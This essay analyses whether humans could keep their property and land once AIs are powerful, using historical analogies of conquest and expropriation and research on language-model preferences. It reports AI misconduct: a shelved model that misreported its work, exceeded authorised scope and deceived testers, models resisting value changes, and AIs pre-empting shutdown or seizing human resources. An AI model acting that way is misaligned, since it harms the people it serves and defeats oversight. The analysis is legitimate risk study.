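A weak party's safety depends most on how others respond to an attack. Suppose a people's land is worth 10 units to an AI, and the people can do 2 units of damage while losing it. The AI gains 8 by taking the land. If two other AIs would each respond by cancelling trade worth 5 to the attacker, the attacker would lose 2 overall. But cancelling trade would also hurt those two AIs, so they need a reason to do it. One common reason is that an attacker who robs one member may later rob another.

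### The hen's eggs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares doubt that AIs would see the robbery of humans as a warning that they could be robbed too. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine two AIs that agree to leave each other's things alone. If one then takes something from humans, the other has no more reason to distrust it than you have to distrust a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn. People enforce one another's property rights but ignore those of animals, and until fairly recently they often ignored those of people from other cultures too.

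An AI's theft from a human warns other AIs about the thief only if honest AIs rob humans less often than cheats do. Suppose one AI in ten is a cheat that would rob anyone it could, including other AIs. If honest AIs never rob humans, any AI that does must be a cheat. If honest AIs rob humans as freely as cheats do, the chance that a thief is a cheat stays at one in ten.

A custom among AIs of respecting humans' property could last, and so could a custom of ignoring it. An honest AI has a selfish reason not to rob humans if other AIs will refuse to deal with anyone who does. Otherwise it has no such reason, and its own thefts help make robbing humans useless as a sign of how an AI will treat other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to strongly prefer a custom that leaves humans out, because the alternative is to pretend that slow and weak creatures control almost everything on Earth. They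 also think AIs may be able to examine one another's minds, and so would not need to judge each other by how they treat humans.

They compare human ownership to a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They don't claim to know when or how the arrangement would end, but they expect the city's humans to end up with nearly all the power. The comparison probably makes human ownership look more fragile than it is. Mice can't sue or make a will, and nobody else's property depends on theirs. A baby can't defend its property either, but courts will protect its inheritance until it grows up. Adults support this partly because they love their children and want the same protection for them, but AIs would need their own reason to protect human property.

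### Claims that begin in human law

The way AIs come to own things might give them a reason to keep recognizing humans as owners. The first AIs to own property will probably get it from humans under human law. An AI that buys a power station owns it because the seller did. If AIs declared that humans had never owned anything, they would cast doubt on their own claim to everything they had bought from humans. To avoid this, they would need a rule that kept their purchases valid and cancelled only the claims humans still held.

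Debts would complicate this. Suppose one AI owes humans 40 and humans owe another AI 30. If the AIs cancel all debts to and from humans, the borrower gains 40 and the lender loses 30, so the lender objects. But if the borrower pays the lender 35, each ends up 5 better off. Together the AIs gain the 10 that the humans lose. Shared debts therefore protect humans only if arranging the cancellation and payment would cost the AIs more than 10, or if the AIs can't trust one another to pay.

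In Germany in the 1930s, shared law and business ties did not protect Jewish owners, whose families had often lived under the same property law as their neighbours for generations. In April 1938 the government ordered Jews to register assets worth more than 5,000 Reichsmarks, and it then forced them to sell or surrender most of what they owned. Other Germans continued to buy, lend and inherit. Registration made it much easier to take one group's property without disturbing everyone else's. Banks and land registries already record most human owners by name, although AIs would find it harder to separate shares that people hold through pension funds and chains of companies.

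### Hume's powerless creatures

The philosopher David Hume argued that rules of property exist because they are useful to the people who keep them. Two equals who might otherwise fight over a field both gain from a rule about who owns it. In the third section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined humans living among rational creatures too weak in body and mind ever to resist. He thought people ought to treat such creatures gently but would owe them no justice, and that the creatures could own nothing in their own right: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". The stronger party would suffer no harm by taking what it wanted, so a rule against taking would be useless to it.

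If AIs were as far above humans as Hume's humans are above these creatures, his argument would leave people with at best the position of a protected reserve. Human intelligence would not change this. As the philosopher Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment*, the creatures are rational enough to obey orders, hand over their possessions and resent having to do so, but they take no part in the conventions that create rights.

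Not all of Hume's own examples fit the passage neatly. He thought it described how humans stand towards animals, but he wrote that Europeans' advantages over Native Americans had only "tempted us to imagine" the same relation there, and that Europeans had then abandoned justice and even humanity. He also observed that men, if united, were strong enough to keep women from owning anything, but that women commonly "break the confederacy" by winning over the men around them. A weaker group may therefore gain rights through its ties to particular members of the stronger group. Humans might do this through AIs that had worked closely with them, if those AIs came to care about them.

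The philosopher Martha Nussbaum rejects the idea that justice requires rough equality of power. If justice is a bargain for mutual advantage, the parties have no reason to include anyone they can already dominate. In *The Moral Status of Animals* (2018), Nussbaum names three problems that involve such large differences in power: justice for people with disabilities, between nations and for animals. In a 2003 lecture, she argued that even John Rawls, the best-known modern theorist of the social contract, could not solve them. Her alternative, the capabilities approach, begins with what a creature must be able to do and be to live a decent life, whether or not it has anything to bargain with. She thinks love and compassion, as well as advantage, hold people together.

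Nussbaum's argument is about what the strong owe the weak. An AI without compassion could understand it and still not care, so the argument wouldn't protect humans from such an AI. But Hume's argument is too pessimistic as a prediction of human behavior. Many countries give enforceable rights to people with severe disabilities who could never retaliate, and those rights exist only because someone with power wanted them to.

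### The Berlin Conference and the "standard of civilization"

From November 1884 to February 1885, fourteen governments, nearly all of them European, met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming African land. They invited no African ruler. Under their final agreement, a power that claimed a new stretch of coast had to notify the others so that they could object, and had to keep enough authority there to protect existing rights. John Kasson, an American delegate, suggested also requiring the consent of the people living on the land, but the conference did not adopt his suggestion.

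African chiefs still had a role in this system. European agents collected hundreds of treaties in which chiefs supposedly gave up their land, and governments showed these to one another as proof of ownership. Governments treated a chief as able to sign land away, but he had nowhere to complain if the agent had deceived him. AI powers might recognise humans in the same limited way. An AI could use a contract with a human seller to defend its purchase against rival AIs, even if none of them would listen to the seller's complaint that the buyer had never paid.

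Countries outside Europe could sometimes become members by meeting what Europeans called the "standard of civilization", which covered a country's strength as well as its conduct. As the political scientist Gerrit Gong describes it, a country had to protect the lives and property of foreigners, maintain working courts and published laws, keep up diplomatic relations and follow international law. It also had to give up customs that Europeans considered uncivilised, and its government had to be able to organise the country's defence.

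Japan gained standing largely by changing its laws. Treaties from the 1850s let foreign consuls, rather than Japanese judges, try their countries' citizens in Japan. The Japanese government introduced European-style legal codes and built a modern army, and in July 1894 Britain agreed to give up its consular courts. Japan had not yet defeated China (1895) or Russia (1905), so it didn't have to win a major war first. But it was already becoming stronger, and Britain had reasons to want its friendship.

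Siam, which Britain and France had agreed to leave independent between their empires, gained fuller international standing by helping the winning side in the First World War. It declared war on Germany in 1917 and sent troops to France, which earned it a place at the peace conference and in the League of Nations. Over the next two decades, foreign governments gave up their special legal rights there.

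Ethiopia had to fight for recognition. The Amharic text of its 1889 treaty with Italy allowed Emperor Menelik to use Italy's help in dealing with other governments, while the Italian text required him to. Italy told the other powers that Ethiopia was now its protectorate, and several accepted this. Menelik protested, but Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence only after his army defeated the Italians at Adwa in 1896. Ethiopia joined the League of Nations in 1923. When Italy invaded again in 1935, the League accepted Ethiopia's complaint, condemned the attack and imposed sanctions, but its members would not make the sacrifices needed to save a fellow member. They kept selling Italy oil, and Italy conquered Ethiopia the following year.

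Military strength was therefore only one way to gain recognition, but a much weaker species might also lack what the other ways required. Japan could copy European laws within a generation, but humans might never qualify if AIs admitted as members only those who could let others inspect their minds and prove that they would keep a promise.

### Recognised states and unrecognised ones

If recognition protects weak states, they should survive better than unrecognised groups that control land, especially after 1945, when governments came to reject conquest. *How States Die* (Lemke 2025) compares recognised states with "territorial contenders". These include Somaliland, which has governed itself since 1991 with almost no foreign recognition, and rebels who can keep a government out of part of its territory.

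The book's chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) reports that death became less likely after 1945, but only for the contenders. This is odd, because a rule among recognised states should protect them first. Lemke attributes the result to studying only the developing world. The improvement that earlier studies found among recognised states does not appear when he leaves out developed countries, which suggests that richer states accounted for much of it.

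The contenders' safety may have improved more than that of recognised states and still be worse. If the contenders' chance of dying in a given year fell from 8 per cent to 4, while the chance for recognised states stayed at 1, the contenders would still die four times as often. Lemke also counts as state deaths some cases in which a contender takes over from a government. In a note on the book, Gleditsch says this may be reasonable but asks whether a takeover by a group that holds no territory might then count too. Gleditsch also thinks the findings are more consistent with a world in which rules matter than with one in which only power does. Lemke found no relation between a state's strength and its death, which is hard to explain if survival depends on strength alone.

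States can also withdraw recognition. Gëzim Visoka argues in a 2024 book, according to a summary by the DCU Conflict Institute, that they do this out of political expediency and not for reasons that match their original grounds for recognising a state. Taiwan's government lost China's seat at the United Nations in 1971. It controlled the same territory as the year before, but more governments now preferred to deal with Beijing. Humans who depended on recognition by AIs could similarly lose it without having done anything differently.

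### AIs as the outsiders

In late 2026 humans are members of political communities and AIs are not. Companies own their AI systems, which can't own property, sue or make contracts on their own account. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting AI legal personhood. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, partly to settle who pays for the damage they cause, but the European Union did not create one. An AI can already exercise some legal powers indirectly if a company's owners let it make the company's decisions, but the owners can dismiss it.

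Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that keeping AIs outside the law is dangerous for humans. A company that discovers its AI has somewhat different goals will want to shut it down or retrain it. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to act first, and the threat of further punishment does little to deter it. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, which corporations already have.

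An example with invented numbers shows how this could help. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side, attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and if both attack, each gets 1. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If trade raises the value of peace to 10 each, a side would still attack if it were sure the other was about to, but it does better by staying peaceful if it thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance that the other will too. Salib and Goldstein think granting rights would also help by showing AIs that humans intend to cooperate.

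They don't expect a right not to be shut down to work as well as contract rights. It would benefit AIs only by making humans worse off, and humans could not credibly promise to keep honouring it as AIs became more capable. In a contract both sides gain, for example when an AI supplies a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Courts can also enforce many small contracts of this kind, but not a single agreement not to exterminate the other side, since nobody would be left to sue.

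Courts could also fine AIs that owned property, which would be a milder penalty than shutdown. Salib and Goldstein suggest basing some fines on how much power an AI gained by breaking a rule, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. They would deny AIs the rights to improve themselves, copy themselves freely and keep their workings private, because each right would make it easier for AIs to become overwhelmingly powerful. They would rather grant the basic rights too early than too late, but accept that these might be very hard to take back once AIs were part of everyday economic life.

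### Whether AIs would come to own everything

One objection is that AIs with property rights would soon own nearly everything. Suppose AIs start with 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 20 per cent a year while human wealth grows by 3 per cent. AIs would own half of everything after about 30 years and 99 per cent after 60. But humans would by then be almost six times as rich as at the start, so their remaining 1 per cent could still pay for a very good life.

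Humans would then be a propertied class with no force of its own. AIs could end up paying for nearly all the courts and police that protect human property, even though they would gain by abolishing that property. In the numerical example above, if an AI became so powerful that attacking a peaceful humanity was worth 12 to it, trade worth 10 would no longer be enough to keep the peace.

Salib and Goldstein reply that trade with humans could remain valuable to very capable AIs, depending on which resource limits them. An AI short of computer chips might give people energy in exchange for looking after its machines, because people don't need advanced chips to live. An AI short of energy would compete with people for something they need, and it might take all the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights will do little good once humans have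 nothing useful left to sell.

Recognising AIs now could give them a reason to keep the existing property law, though it would not oblige them to recognise humans later. They would hold their own wealth under that law, and cancelling human claims would mean sorting through years of contracts between humans and AIs. But the same law would also let them buy what they need to stop depending on humans.

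### Whether AI models favour other AIs

Some language models already seem to prefer offers that other models have written. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between paired consumer products, scientific papers and films, with one description in each pair written by a human and the other by a model. When GPT-4 wrote the product descriptions, models chose the AI-written one 89 per cent of the time, and human judges chose it 36 per cent. The gap was smaller for papers (78 against 61 per cent) and films (70 against 58). There were only thirteen human judges, so their figures are rough, and all five models are now old.

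The experiment didn't tell the models who had written each description, so they may have just liked a certain style. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed the results to find out whether each model favoured its own writing in particular. On average, models chose their own text only about 2 percentage points more often than their general preferences would predict, a difference small enough to be chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a difference of 5 points. The models shared a taste for AI-written text, including text from other companies' models. In half of the test runs for which records exist, at least 40 per cent of the choices depended only on the order of the descriptions.

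Models may also favour AI as a topic. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) asked models to estimate salaries and found that changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the estimate by about 10 per cent. But a model could overestimate salaries for AI jobs without treating an AI as a better trading partner than a person.

If companies let such models choose suppliers or applicants, people who write for themselves could lose work to people who use AI. Laurito and colleagues call the price of access to a good model a "gate tax" on anyone who wants to avoid this disadvantage. People can at least pay this tax, but they would have a much harder time if AIs preferred partners whose code they could inspect, because no writing assistant could give a person inspectable code.

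## Shared norms

Austria was a recognised state when Germany annexed it in March 1938. It belonged to the League of Nations and had embassies in the main capitals. But the norm against conquering a recognised state was weak, and most governments accepted the annexation within weeks. Recognition brings a party under the rules, but norms determine what the rules forbid and whether the powers obey them when they would gain by breaking them.

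A strong norm can also forbid less than the weak would like. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, points out that the Soviet Union installed a friendlier government in Hungary in 1956 without claiming any Hungarian land. Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia in 1978, where it claimed only a few islands. Neither broke the rule against redrawing borders by force. AI powers that kept a similar rule might still choose who governed a human city, even if they never took it.

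### How a norm can protect the weak

A power may hold a norm sincerely, so that it doesn't seriously consider breaking it. Fazal thinks some states have come to hold the norm against conquest this way. Only a sincere norm works when nobody is watching and the victim has no allies. An AI could hold one without loving people, just as an accountant can be honest without loving her clients. But the norm would have to survive retraining and carry over to the AI's successors, and it would have to cover humans. If an AI had sincerely learned only not to rob those who could retaliate, it would still be a great danger to people, even though other AIs would be safe from it.

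A strong power may also enforce a norm that others would otherwise break. Among AIs, the enforcer would have to be stronger than the violator or lead a coalition that is, and it would need a reason to take on the burden. In a balance of power, punishing a large AI would always require a coalition.

Powerful AIs may also keep a norm against robbing humans because breaking it would damage a reputation they need. Suppose an AI earns 5 in each period by trading with other AIs, and values income in each period at 90 per cent of income in the period before. Its future trade is worth 45. It could gain 30 by robbing humans once. If every partner would then stop trading with it, the AI does better by leaving humans alone. If it would lose only half of its future trade, worth 22.5, it does better by robbing them. In this example, the norm holds only if the AI expects robbery to end more than two-thirds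 of its future trade.

Yudkowsky and Soares used their example of hen's eggs to ask whether other AIs would treat a robbery of humans as a bad sign. The robbery would also harm the robber's reputation only if the other AIs knew who did it. A company that cheats its customers can't easily become a different company, but an AI might send a copy to rob humans under a new name while it went on trading as before.

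### Fazal and Altman on conquest after 1945

According to Fazal, a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when there were about a third as many states as today. At the same rate per state, today's world would lose about one a year. After 1945, violent state death almost ceased.

Fazal (2008), in *State Death*, gives much of the credit to a norm against conquest that the United States backed. Woodrow Wilson promoted it after the First World War, when the United States had already finished expanding across Native American land and had little further conquest to give up. After 1945 the United States was much stronger than its allies and helped to write the norm into the UN Charter. Newly independent states put similar promises into the founding documents of the Arab League and the Organization of African Unity. Many disliked the borders they had inherited but expected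 to lose more by fighting over them.

An American-led alliance drove Iraq out of Kuwait after Iraq tried to annex it in 1990. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, other states imposed sanctions and sent weapons but did not fight, partly because Russia has nuclear weapons. Enforcement is therefore weakest against violators who can do the most damage. Fazal also thinks the mild response to Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 probably encouraged the later invasion. In an interview soon after the annexation (*Tanisha Fazal*, E-International Relations, 2014), she noted that Russia had gone to some trouble to look law-abiding, for example by sending soldiers without insignia. Russia evidently thought it was worth pretending to obey the norm, but Ukraine still lost Crimea.

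The political scientist Dan Altman doubts that the norm against conquest explains most of its decline. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) collected attempts to take all or part of a country. He found that attempts on whole states had become rare, but that attempts on small pieces had continued and were much more common than earlier studies had recognised. The method changed most. Before 1945 a conqueror would often start a war and then occupy as much as it could. Later conquerors more often seized a small area quickly and hoped that the victim would not think it worth a war. They came to prefer places with few inhabitants and no garrison. If states were obeying a rule against taking land, these small seizures should have declined too. Altman concludes that conquest declined because states avoid starting wars. His 2026 book *Taking Territory*, introduced in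 the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), again argues that small seizures have persisted.

The two explanations are hard to separate, because a norm can be part of the reason a large seizure leads to war. Fazal herself mentions nuclear weapons, which made great wars more frightening, and trade, which let countries buy what they might once have conquered. But *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* found no improvement after 1945 among recognised states in the developing world, which weakens the case that the norm was the main cause.

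Even a willing enforcer may let small seizures go unpunished. Suppose a strong AI would lose 20 units if the rule against taking human land collapsed, and would lose 4 by punishing a violator. If another AI seizes a whole country and goes unpunished, the chance of collapse rises by 50 percentage points. Punishment prevents an expected loss of 10, so the strong AI acts. If the other AI takes an empty stretch of desert, the chance rises by only 10 percentage points. Punishment then prevents an expected loss of 2, so the strong AI does nothing. A violator could therefore take a large area of desert through a series of small seizures.

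Fazal's explanation implies that a norm protecting humans would last only while some power or coalition was able and willing to enforce it. *State Death* warns that conquest may become common again if American power or preferences change. Altman's explanation is worse news for a people that cannot fight. If powers hold back only where a seizure might start a war, humans are safe only where taking their land would provoke a rival AI or humans who can still do damage. Humans would probably first lose places that hardly anyone lives in or guards, such as deserts and the sea floor, each of which would look too small to fight over.

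### A strict norm that left out the weak

Both explanations treat strong limits on conquest as new. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, argues that European empires already observed such limits among themselves in the nineteenth century. Between 1815 and 1914 they took no colonial territory from one another by force, even as they violently subjugated other peoples across much of Africa and Asia.

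In July 1898 a small French expedition reached Fashoda, on the upper Nile, after a two-year march across Africa. A much larger British-led force arrived in September. Its commander, Kitchener, was polite to the French officers, and the two sides left the matter to their governments. France withdrew a few months later. Earlier that September, Kitchener's army had killed about 10,000 Sudanese at Omdurman, on its way to take control of the country.

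Goettlich cites figures showing that competition for colonies was at issue in 4 of 29 wars between European powers from 1715 to 1814, and in none of 18 from 1815 to 1914. These numbers prove little on their own, because even at the earlier rate there would have been about a 7 per cent chance of no colonial war among the 18. The stronger evidence is that several rival empires shared thousands of miles of new borders for a century without one conquering another's colony.

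Goettlich explains this mainly by the empires' shared legal ideas. They had agreed on fixed boundaries and saw themselves as a community of "civilised" nations. They thought a war among Europeans would defeat their purposes in the colonies, which were trade and civilisation. Fear must have helped too, since France backed down at Fashoda partly because it could not match the British navy. The rule did not need a dominant enforcer, because each empire could hurt the others and expected to deal with them again. Africans and Asians had no such protection. The philosopher John Stuart Mill even argued that no conduct towards a "barbarous" people could violate the law of nations.

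AI powers might keep an equally strict rule about one another's data centres. That would make war between them less likely, and so reduce the danger of humans dying in the crossfire, but it wouldn't stop the AIs from taking human land. People usually worry that the present norm against conquest will collapse. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls it a crumbling pillar. Goettlich thinks powers are more likely to change how they apply such a norm than to abandon it. For humans, a change in whom the norm covers could be as bad as its collapse.

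### Taking property by law: the English monasteries

Hanson's retirees need a norm that protects property rather than borders. English monks and nuns relied on such a norm for centuries. They owned a large part of England's farmland and had no soldiers, but most of their neighbours believed that robbing them was a sin. They also had recognition, since about thirty abbots sat in the House of Lords. But between 1536 and 1541 Henry VIII took everything that some 800 religious houses owned, nearly all of it by legal means.

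His officials began in 1535 by surveying what every church institution earned. They also toured the monasteries collecting stories of misconduct. In 1536 Parliament gave the king all houses with an income below £200 a year, on the grounds that small houses were corrupt. The same act praised the larger ones, which made it easier for the great abbots to let it pass.

That autumn tens of thousands of people in the north of England rebelled, partly to defend the monasteries. The king's commander persuaded them to go home by promising a pardon and a new parliament. After some smaller risings early the next year, the government executed about 200 people, including several abbots and monks. From then on royal officials visited the larger houses one by one and invited them to surrender. Monks who signed received a pension for life. In 1539 the government executed three abbots whose houses had not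 surrendered, and Parliament confirmed the king's title to the houses that had surrendered. The last abbey surrendered in March 1540.

Pensions were a cheap way to avoid a fight. For example, if a monastery's lands earned £300 a year and its twenty monks each accepted a pension of £5 a year, the king would gain £200 a year at once, and the full £300 once the last monk had died.

The norm that nobody should lose property except by law survived Henry VIII's seizure of the monasteries. Tenants generally kept their leases, and the monasteries' creditors could claim their money from a new royal court. Henry sold much of the land to nobles and gentry, which gave them a strong reason to defend the new arrangement. His Catholic daughter Mary restored the Pope's authority in the 1550s, but Parliament agreed only after the Pope's representative had let the new owners keep their land. These owners sat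 in Parliament and could raise armed men, and the norm protected them from the Pope even though it had not protected the monks from the king.

Hanson's argument about the fear of being next was partly true of England. In 1547 the government seized the endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead, but it largely left ordinary landowners' property alone. Everyone could see the line between church property and other property, so the case fits Grace's worry about obvious dividing lines well.

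Humans could lose their property to AIs in the same way if AIs wrote or interpreted the law. Monks owned nothing personally, because everything belonged to their monastery, which existed only as long as the law allowed. Much human wealth today likewise belongs to companies and pension funds, which a legislature can dissolve or tax without sending soldiers to anyone's home. An AI that had sincerely learned to obey the law would not necessarily object to this. It would also need a norm about how to treat owners that limited which laws it was willing to make.

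### Whether AIs would share human norms

Language models learn from human writing, much of it by people who condemn theft and believe in keeping promises. Developers then train the models to be honest and respect the law. European empires came to share rules over centuries of dealing with one another, but AIs might start with shared rules because they were trained on much the same text. If those rules came from humans, the AIs would not need to negotiate with humans to acquire them.

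But an AI can know a norm without being motivated to follow it, just as a novelist can write a convincing saint or murderer without being either. Human writing also records many norms that excluded the weak, so an AI could learn from it that the powerful have obligations only to one another. Developers now train models partly by rewarding them for finishing tasks, which can teach a model to treat a rule as an obstacle. As AIs write more of the text and design more of the tasks that train later AIs, human writing may also have less influence on the norms those AIs learn.

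Researchers have tried to find out what models value by giving them choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these events and asked which one each model preferred. A model with random preferences would often produce cycles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples formed a cycle.

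Larger models tended to dislike outcomes in which an AI gained power by physical force, although some capable models were exceptions. This is about the closest thing in the study to a norm against conquest. But GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones.

These exchange rates need some care. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the value a model places on N lives in a country X follows

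U = a ln N + b,

and they fit a and b to the model's choices. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power of (the gap in b divided by a). With a = 1, a gap of 2.3 means that one life in one country is worth ten in the other. With a = 0.5, the same gap means that one is worth a hundred. A model that pays little attention to the number of lives, and so has a small a, can therefore produce a shocking exchange rate from a modest preference between countries.

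The models' preferences also became more alike as the models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on much the same data. The growing similarity supports the idea that AIs would share norms with one another, but they would share any defects too. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed, which would help good norms last but make bad ones harder to correct.

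Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that the preferences are as orderly as they look. They took 100 statements, mostly versions of those in *Utility Engineering*, and wrote three weaker and three stronger variants of each. For example, the versions of a statement about a medical treatment might range from one where it slightly eases a disease to one where it cures it. They then compared all seven versions with 30 fixed statements. If a model prefers the treatment that eases the disease to a new park, it should also prefer the cure to the park. GPT-5.4, released in 2026, was consistent in only 41.3 per cent of these comparisons, meaning that it never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one. The figure rose to 58.6 per cent when the model could reason before answering. A smaller version of the model reached 74.3 per cent.

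This test is strict in that one small dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure, but lenient in that a model passes if it never chooses any of the seven versions. The scores are far higher than random answers would produce. But a norm has to hold when the temptation grows a little or the wording changes, and a model whose preferences reverse under such small variations can't yet be relied on to keep one. The improvement from reasoning is somewhat encouraging, because an AI power would presumably reason before a decision as serious as seizing a power station.

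Both studies asked models what they preferred but did not make them act on their answers. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten companies carry out the tasks they chose. The models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. With other features equal, a model would choose such a question over an ordinary one only about 14 per cent of the time. Developers train models to be honest, and these models mostly seem to have obeyed the letter of that norm by avoiding situations where honesty would be uncomfortable, as people also do. An AI with a similar attitude to human property might never steal anything and still find reasons not to notice when another AI did.

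The models also nearly always preferred questions that resembled what they wrote when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues could not explain this preference by what developers had rewarded, so some of what AIs come to value may surprise the people who train them, for better or worse. The study also cites research in which almost all models professed the same values but often did not follow them.

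### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found it more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

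Staying within scope is a simple version of a property norm, since it means using only what you have permission to use. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model sometimes reached for outside tools and services even when that could be unsafe. It had also become less "lazy", meaning it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain said it was hard to train a model to push through obstacles while keeping to its permitted scope. More persistent models meet more situations in which breaking a rule would help, so they need stronger norms just to behave as well as before.

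OpenAI has not shown that the model wanted anything for itself, and the press reports give no figures for how often it misbehaved. The norm in this case also had an enforcer, because OpenAI could see what the model had done and gave up a product launch over it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will keep the underlying model for later versions and use training that rewards the correct behaviour. That may teach the model to respect people's limits, or only to respect them when it expects someone to check. Its behaviour would look the same in most tests either way, and the difference would be greatest in an AI power that nobody could check.

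## How the features together pick out an analogy

A weak people may have several protections at once, or none. Its position depends mainly on the strongest protection it still has. Four questions, asked in order from what the people can do for themselves to what somebody else happens to want, are therefore usually enough to identify the political analogy that fits.

1. Can humans make an attack cost more than it gains? If so, they are a recognised small state, or a great power if they also have a say in everyone else's disputes. Where other powers enforce a norm against conquest, humans need less force of their own, because an attacker has more to lose. Without recognition they may have to fight before anyone takes them seriously, as Ethiopia did in 1896.
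2. If not, can they turn to a rival power? A rival that will defend them makes them a protectorate. If each power would merely rather leave them alone than see the other take them, they are a buffer state. Recognition lets them sign a treaty with the rival in their own name, and a norm of keeping treaties makes the rival's promise worth more.
3. If not, is their output worth more than what would replace it? If so, they are a subject labour force. Recognition and norms can turn the same workers into employees who keep their wages and can sue for them.
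4. If not, does sparing them cost less than someone values their survival? If so, they are a protected reserve, and otherwise a displaced people. But if the powers recognise humans as owners and punish theft, humans are a propertied class without force, and nobody has to care whether they live.

Oil states show how much recognition can matter to people whose work a ruler doesn't need. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman spend oil money on jobs and subsidies for citizens. The citizens have little political power, but their rulers accept that they have a claim on the money. Migrants do much of the work in both countries but have no such claim. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that earn most of their income from oil, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.

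### Applying the test to historical cases

| Case | First question with the answer "yes" | Did the powers' rules cover them? | Position the test selects | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 1896 | Attack cost more than it gained | Disputed | Recognised small state | It beat Italy and stayed independent |
| Small states after 1945 | Attack cost too much, often because of other states' reactions | Yes | Recognised small state | Nearly all survived |
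| Great Lakes peoples before 1763 | A rival to turn to | Partly | Between buffer state and protectorate | They kept most of their land and ran their own affairs |
| Siam, 1896 | A rival to turn to | Partly | Buffer state | It survived but lost outlying territory |
| Poland, 1772 | A rival to turn to | Yes | Buffer state | Its neighbours divided it |
| Andean villages supplying Potosí | Output worth more than its replacement | Partly | Subject labour force | Spain forced their men to work in the mines |
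| African peoples after the Berlin Conference | For many, output worth more than its replacement | Only as sellers of land | Subject labour force | Colonial rule, often with forced labour |
| Jewish Germans, 1938 | Output worth more than its replacement | No longer | Subject labour force | The state robbed them and later murdered most of those who had not escaped |
| English monasteries, 1536 | None | Yes | Propertied class without force | The king took everything |
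| Cherokee, 1830s | None | Partly | Displaced people | The army removed them |
| Aboriginal Australians | None | No | Displaced people | Settlers took the land, and many people died |

Anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each story ended, so the matches prove little. The mismatches are more useful.

Poland had rival powers to turn to, but they preferred a share of Poland to a free Poland. The question about a rival should therefore be the stricter one of whether it would rather defend these people than divide them. Rival AIs might often prefer to divide them if they could trust each other to keep to the division.

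The test correctly classes the English monasteries as owners who relied on rules, but it can't show how long such a position will last. The king enforced those rules, and he wanted the monasteries' land. Mohseni points out that if laws still protect people who have lost all their leverage, something must be enforcing those laws. Among powerful AIs, the enforcer would be either another AI, whose concern for humans then matters, or a constraint inside the AI itself.

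Jewish Germans worked, paid taxes and included many of the country's doctors and scientists. A government interested only in gain would have kept taxing them. The test assumes that a power compares what it gains and loses, so it fails for a power that wants a people gone. Usefulness would not protect humans from such an AI. They would need to be able to fight it or find a rival willing to defend them.

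The test can also be too pessimistic, because it considers each protection separately and small ones can add up. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people loses some output if they stop working and more if they fight. A deal that leaves people as well off as before AI is possible only if the two losses together exceed the share of resources people need. Suppose people need 10 per cent. If the AI would lose 6 per cent of its output without their work, and they could destroy another 6 per cent by fighting, neither loss alone exceeds 10 per cent, but together they total 12 per cent.

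### Thompson's three conditions

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Thompson argues that the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, requires three conditions at once: humans can't credibly punish the AI, they have no exit option, and the AI cares little about the future.

Punishment and exit also appear in the ordered test. But Thompson considers the AI's patience instead of the value of human output, and patience protects people only while they are worth taxing. The AI in the model can't clear people off the land and use it without them, so the worst it can do is rob them forever, and extinction can't happen in the model.

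Thompson defends human work with comparative advantage, which explains why a superintelligence wouldn't spend its own attention on mining zinc. But it doesn't explain why the superintelligence would leave the mine to people if a simple machine could do the same work without also needing farmland.

If the AI can replace people, Thompson's three safeguards no longer all protect them. Punishment still works, because people can do damage even when their work isn't needed. Exit mostly stops working, because a rival doesn't need people either. Patience can make matters worse, since a patient AI is more willing to invest upfront in machines that will earn more forever. Thompson's claim is convincing for an AI that will need human workers for as long as it rules them, and much weaker for any other.

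### Why the protections can fail together

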